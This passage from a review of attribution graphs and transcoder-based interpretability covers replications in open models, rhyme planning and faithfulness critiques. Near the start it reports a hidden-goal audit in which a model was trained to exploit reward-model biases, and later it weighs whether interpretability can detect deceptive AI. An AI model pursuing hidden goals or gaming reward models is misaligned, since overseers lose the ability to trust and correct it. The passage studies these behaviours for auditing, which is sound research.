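With p = 20% and s = 25%, this gives 0.15 ÷ 0.95, or about 16%, so the search has hardly changed the probability. If s were 95%, the result would be about 1%. Nobody has measured s for attribution graphs, and the share of prompts that gave satisfying insight is not an estimate of it.

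A positive finding can be much more informative. In the hidden-goal study, another team had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One of these supposed biases was toward poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for the biases that was active in all 100 of their test conversations, whatever the subject. In one example, suppressing the bias features lowered the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. But they already knew the model's goal and used that knowledge to identify several of the features, so an auditor looking for an unknown goal would have a harder task.

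### What Anthropic did next

Lindsey and colleagues called their method a "stepping stone" and expected to replace it. Four months later, Kamath and colleagues published a way to explain attention. An attention layer contains many attention heads, each with its own attention pattern. A head decides where to look by computing a score for each pair of positions, and the score depends on the activity at both. If x is the activity at the position that is looking and z the activity at the position it might look at, then

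score = xᵀ W z

where W holds the head's learned weights. Both x and z are approximately sums of features. Multiplying out the product therefore gives one term for every pair of features, and the largest terms show which pairs drew the head's attention.

The researchers returned to the prompts that the original graphs had failed to explain. In the "Aunt Sally" example, some attention heads first mark "Sally" as a name that follows "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names, especially names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names instead.

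For the question about the war, the heads responded to "correct answer" features on the 1945 option, especially when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. This confirmed the main part of an earlier guess. Error nodes hid the inputs from other words, so the analysis only partly explained how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

The method also showed, to the researchers' surprise, that when the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, some attention heads responded when the colour and the fruit matched, and others when they clashed. Changing "yellow" to "red" in the input to these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The model did not appear to recall the banana's colour first and then compare it with the one in the question.

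This repair has drawbacks. The number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the distance between two layers, so Kamath and colleagues needed features at every layer to break the routes into single steps. They replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders, networks that split the activity at one layer into features without imitating the MLP. The alternatives they tried produced more error, and error nodes dominated the resulting graphs. With sparse autoencoders, effects that pass through an MLP layer are no longer linear, and an explanation may hold only for the exact prompt studied. The method also doesn't automatically show why a head ignored other positions, which can be just as important as why it attended to the one it did.

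Mechanistic faithfulness proved a deeper worry. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note with preliminary results, built a small case in which a transcoder learns a mechanism that the original does not have. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Trained on random lists, the transcoder recovered these two parts for each number. Olah then made 5% of the training data a single repeated list, which began with three ones and was otherwise zero. The transcoder developed an extra feature that recognised this list and produced the whole answer at once.

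The original network has no feature for the repeated list and treats it like any other list. The penalty on active features led the transcoder to memorize the list, because one feature could then replace three. Its output on the list was still correct, so measuring reconstruction error on similar data would not reveal the problem. But the two networks could differ on inputs unlike the training data, and those inputs matter most for safety.

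Olah's remedy was to compare how the two networks respond to small changes in their input, as well as what they output. In the original, changing the first number affects only the first result, but in the transcoder, on the repeated list, each of the first three results depended on all three numbers. Penalizing such differences during training removed the memorized feature, although some of the other features remained slightly distorted. Olah cautions that an exact match may not be desirable in a real language model, where each neuron helps represent several concepts. The note shows that this failure can happen, but not how often it does in a transcoder for a model like Claude 3.5 Haiku.

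Anthropic has since tried the graphs on much newer models. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests, Anthropic lists attribution graphs among the interpretability methods it "experimented with" as practical tools during its alignment assessment. The others included sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. Using the graphs as one of several aids to investigation fits the warning Lindsey and colleagues gave in 2025 better than using them as a test a model could pass.

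## How did researchers outside Anthropic judge and test the claims?

Nobody outside Anthropic can rerun the original experiments, because neither Claude 3.5 Haiku nor its transcoder is public. Outside researchers have instead looked for the same mechanisms in openly available models, most of them small. Finding a mechanism in one of these models shows that it is not peculiar to Claude, but failing to find it is harder to interpret, since a model with 2 billion parameters may lack an ability that Haiku has.

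### The joint report of August 2025

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published *The Circuits Research Landscape* in August 2025. It is only partly an outside assessment, because the contributors included Lindsey and Ameisen, who led the original papers. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme had by then released circuit-tracer, a free library that builds attribution graphs for open models such as Google's Gemma-2-2B. EleutherAI and Goodfire wrote their own versions of the library. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the website Neuronpedia by the time the report came out.

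Many of the original findings reappeared. Given a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Gemma-2-2B activated "Texas" features and then "say Austin" features, and its graph also contained the direct path from Dallas to Austin. Goodfire studied how the older model GPT-2 continues "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next number has to be larger than 11, and found several rules of thumb. Some features promoted larger numbers only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, others promoted large numbers whatever the year, and one promoted even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task. An earlier study of the same task had produced somewhat different results, and the landscape report attributes the narrowness of the features to the training objective of sparse transcoders.

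The failure that matters most for Anthropic's claims concerns addition. Other researchers had found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition show no helix, only lookup-table features for particular combinations of digits. According to the landscape report, transcoders can "shatter" such geometric structures because they are trained to preserve information, not shape. The lookup features in the 36 + 59 study may therefore be fragments of a smoother structure. Anthropic's interventions still show that the features affect the answer, but the lookup table may not be the best description of how the model adds.

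A graph also shows only how a model computes one sum, such as 57 + 39, so researchers would have to compare many graphs to find the general procedure. In many other cases, error nodes were so common that the researchers could not trace the important steps.

The authors also compared transcoder designs on GPT-2, using 260 prompts. Cross-layer transcoders generally got better replacement scores than separate transcoders for each layer, though not dramatically, even with roughly equal numbers of parameters. They then tried training transcoders directly to make the replacement model's predictions more like the original's. This reduced the difference in predictions from 0.33 to 0.20 on a standard measure, but the replacement score also dropped slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

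The researchers could not explain why cross-layer connections help. One idea is that part of an MLP's computation is linear and the connections carry that part forward. If so, a transcoder with a separate linear path should perform as well as one with cross-layer connections, but on GPT-2 it did not.

### Dallas without a transcoder

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct handles the same kind of question, using individual neurons inside the MLP layers instead of a transcoder. They scored each neuron by multiplying its activation by the rate at which the output changes with that activation, while holding attention patterns and other non-linear steps fixed.

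For the Dallas question, the automatic trace returned 257 neurons. The researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups Anthropic had found in Haiku. Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer in the expected direction for every group except "state". Suppressing "Texas", for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. On most of a set of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

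This is the strongest outside support for any of the case studies, because it used a different model and different units of analysis. Choosing 23 of the 257 neurons by hand could have favored the expected groups, but the interventions would probably have failed if the groups had been arbitrary.

The study is also a criticism of Anthropic's method. Arora and colleagues measured how well small sets of neurons account for a model's choice between verb forms such as "is" and "are":

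faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) ÷ (m(model) − m(nothing))

m is the model's preference for the correct verb over the wrong one. For m(circuit), the researchers replace all neurons outside the chosen set with their average activity, and for m(nothing) they replace every neuron. To use invented numbers, if the preference is 4 for the full model, 3.8 for the circuit and 0 with every neuron replaced, the faithfulness is 0.95. About 200 neurons were enough to bring faithfulness close to 1. Neuron circuits were as compact as circuits made from sparse autoencoder features, and they have no error nodes because neurons are the model's own parts.

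Anthropic's case for transcoders rests on the view that neurons are too tangled to interpret. Arora and colleagues point out that Ameisen and colleagues compared transcoders only with neurons selected by how active they were, and did not apply their own gradient-based tracing to neurons. But Arora and colleagues' evidence comes from fairly simple tasks, and they concede that a reasonably complete neuron circuit is still too large for a person to read easily. In *ADAG* (2026), the same group automated the grouping and labelling that Anthropic's researchers had done by hand.

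### Do other models plan their rhymes?

Researchers have tested the poetry result the most, and their answers depend on what counts as planning. Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, who works at Anthropic, set two conditions for planning. In forward planning, a model has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between so that they lead up to the later word.

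The simplest case they tested is the choice between "a" and "an". To continue "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant", a model has to write the correct article before the noun. Among the Qwen-3 models, the 14-billion-parameter version wrote "an" in over 80% of the cases that needed it, while the smallest versions always wrote "a". Suppressing the features for the planned noun made "an" less likely, so the 14-billion-parameter model does some planning, in both senses, one word ahead.

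Couplets were harder. Hanna and Ameisen suppressed the rhyme features at the end of the first line and boosted those from another couplet. The larger models adopted the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases, compared with a normal rhyming rate of around 60%. This indicates forward planning, but there was little sign of backward planning, because the lines the models wrote after this change led to the new rhyme no better than their original lines did.

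In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025), Nainani, Watts and colleagues gave Anthropic's carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which continued it with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Features promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so the model seems to have improvised. The researchers applied the same criteria to 60 programming tasks that the model could solve. They found planning in 13 and improvisation in 11, and could not classify the other 36. In one planned case, the model had to sort a list by its second element. A feature for the "1" that would later select that element was already influencing the output when the model wrote a comma. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed its test.

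Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a much more positive conclusion from 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To push a model from one rhyme to another, they added a vector at a single token:

vector = 1.5 × (average activity for rhyme B − average activity for rhyme A)

After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When Maar and colleagues steered it towards an "-ight" rhyme, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Steering worked in every model at the last word of the first line, but at the line break, where Anthropic found its effect, it had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Maar and colleagues call this kind of planning universal.

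That goes further than the steering results allow. Even a model that improvised its rhyme at the end of the second line would take the sound from the last word of the first line, so changing that word's representation would change the rhyme. In a more convincing test, they deleted the first line and the final rhyme, then asked the models to finish what was left of the second line. All the models produced the right rhyme more often than chance, even though nothing in the prompt now called for one, so the earlier words in the second line must have been leading towards it. Hanna and Ameisen had left the first line in place, which may partly explain why they saw so little backward planning.

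In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested separately whether a model stores information about the coming rhyme at the line break and whether it uses the information stored there. In the largest models of three families, a simple classifier could read the rhyme from the activity at the line break. Ma and Rui then replaced this activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme, while the Qwen and Llama models still depended on the last word of the first line. Jacopin made a similar replacement in Gemma 2 2B, and it had almost no effect.

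| Model | Change at the line break | Lines that followed the change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku (original study) | Feature for a new final word added | 70% of 25 poems |
| Gemma-3-27B (*Where's the Plan?*) | Activity replaced at the most effective layer | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B (*Where's the Plan?*) | Activity replaced at any one layer | Near zero |
| Gemma 2 2B (Jacopin) | Activity replaced at every layer | 0.9%, against 0.3% with no change |

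The 63% comes from only five pairs of prompts and has a margin of error from 48% to 78%, but the contrast with the other large models is too big to be chance. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads that carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break.

Jacopin also inserted features for a new rhyme word at the line break, as Anthropic had done. In one set of 720 lines, the inserted word became the first word of the line 703 times, but the effect did not last, and the rhyme at the end stayed the same. A rhyme plan at the line break therefore exists in at least one model family besides Claude. Size alone does not produce such a plan, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rhymes without using one.

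### Shared concepts when English is absent

Anthropic had compared only two models across languages, without varying their training data. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, varying the share of English text between 20% and 90%, and trained a cross-layer transcoder for each model. They also trained a model on only the four non-English languages.

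They scored each feature by how evenly its activity was spread over the languages:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₅ log p₅) ÷ log 5

where p₁ is the share of the feature's activity that falls in the first language, and so on. A feature active in only one language scores 0 and one equally active in all five scores 1. A feature split evenly between two languages scores 0.43.

In the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output, as it did in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model that had never been trained on English showed the same rise and fall, so languages can share features in the middle layers without English as a hub. But features for other languages overlapped more with English ones as English's share of the data grew. The 12-layer models have only about 178 million parameters, but Harrasse and colleagues saw the same pattern in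 Llama-3.2-1B.

The evidence that a small, separate set of features selects a model's output language is weaker than the evidence for concepts shared across languages. Harrasse and colleagues switched off a few late-layer features for one language and inserted those for another. This moved the right word in the new language up the model's ranking, but making it the top choice usually required further changes. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) reports that no small set of features switched the language in tests with sparse autoencoders of two sizes, even with as many as 100 features at four times the basic strength. Anthropic did switch Haiku's language with a group of features, but only by boosting them strongly.

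### How much depends on the transcoder?

Two graphs of the same computation can differ because of choices the researcher makes, such as the pruning settings. *CIRCUS* (2026) tests the effect of these settings by pruning a graph in several ways and giving each edge a stability score, the fraction of the pruned graphs that still contain it. An edge that remains under 20 out of 25 settings scores 0.8. A high score means the edge does not depend on one particular pruning setting, but even an edge that remains under every setting could come from a flaw in the transcoder.

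The choice of transcoder can matter far more. Jacopin ran one steering procedure on seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. The best intervention made the inserted word 3.8 times as likely in the weakest combination and almost 10 million times as likely in the strongest, so testing just one combination could have led to a very different conclusion. The effect varied more with the transcoder than with the model. In one model, inserting a different feature raised the factor from 3.5 to 33,860. Many of these large ratios start from tiny probabilities, and the text changed noticeably in only two of the seven combinations.

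A more basic objection is that training may reward cross-layer transcoders for getting a model's steps wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, first posted on the forum LessWrong in 2025, tests this on a toy network that computes logical functions in known steps. The transcoder produced the right output but left out the intermediate steps, replacing computations that took several successive steps with a sum of single-step ones.

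For example, suppose a network's first layer computes whether exactly one of two switches, a and b, is on, and its second layer combines that result with a third switch, c. A faithful transcoder needs an active feature at each layer. A cross-layer transcoder can instead use a single first-layer feature that detects the exact setting of all three switches and writes the results for both layers. The training penalty on active features favours this version because it has one active feature instead of two. Unlike the memorized list in Olah's toy model, this fault arises from the cross-layer design.

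In a discussion of the work, Georg Lange, one of its authors, thought that testing a transcoder on unfamiliar inputs might help expose the problem but would not settle the matter. Two systems could give the right answer to every multiplication problem even if one used repeated addition and the other used the method taught in schools. The evidence from real language models is still preliminary. In work that began as a one-week project, the researchers found cases where cross-layer and per-layer transcoders produced sharply different accounts of the same behaviour.

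In the Dallas study, the "Texas" step is probably real, because the method found it despite tending to delete intermediate steps, and Arora and colleagues also found one without using a transcoder. The shortcut from "Dallas" to "say Austin" is more doubtful, because a cross-layer transcoder might create such an edge by skipping a step.

OpenMOSS, a research group at Fudan University in Shanghai, has also worked on explaining attention, which Anthropic's method does not do. The group trained replacements for the attention layers as well as the MLP layers, so that a graph can include interpretable attention components.

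### Is the work useful for safety?

In the landscape report, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and Anthropic's Jack Lindsey list ways to form a hypothesis about a model that take less effort, such as reading its written reasoning and seeing how it responds to well-chosen prompts. They ask for tests in which researchers plant a secret or a hidden goal in a model and measure which tools help others find it. Such a test would compare attribution graphs with the alternatives on a task where the right answer is known.

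Much of the evidence in the wider dispute about interpretability research does not come from attribution graphs. In March 2025, the same month as Anthropic's papers, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results on sparse autoencoders. When the team tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, simple classifiers trained directly on a model's activity did better than those built on sparse autoencoder features, especially on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. The team decided to give sparse autoencoder research a lower priority. Transcoders rely on a similar idea, so the result is a reason for caution about them, but the team did not test whether attribution graphs explain a computation correctly.

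Nanda argued later in 2025 that interpretability would not reliably detect deceptive AI, though it could be one safeguard among several. Anthropic's own warning is similar: failing to find problems in a model proves little. Late that year, Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind called for a "pragmatic" approach, in which researchers start from a concrete safety problem, try simple methods first and judge their work by measurable progress on the problem. By that standard, correctly explaining how a model rhymes would count for little unless the same tools also solved a problem that simpler tools could not.

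In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued more broadly against mechanistic interpretability. He said that large models are too complex to reduce to mechanisms a person could follow, and preferred to study high-level patterns of activity across a whole network. Anthropic's case studies partly answer this objection by showing that researchers can explain some individual behaviours in a commercial model, but he doubts that such explanations will ever lead to an understanding of the whole model.
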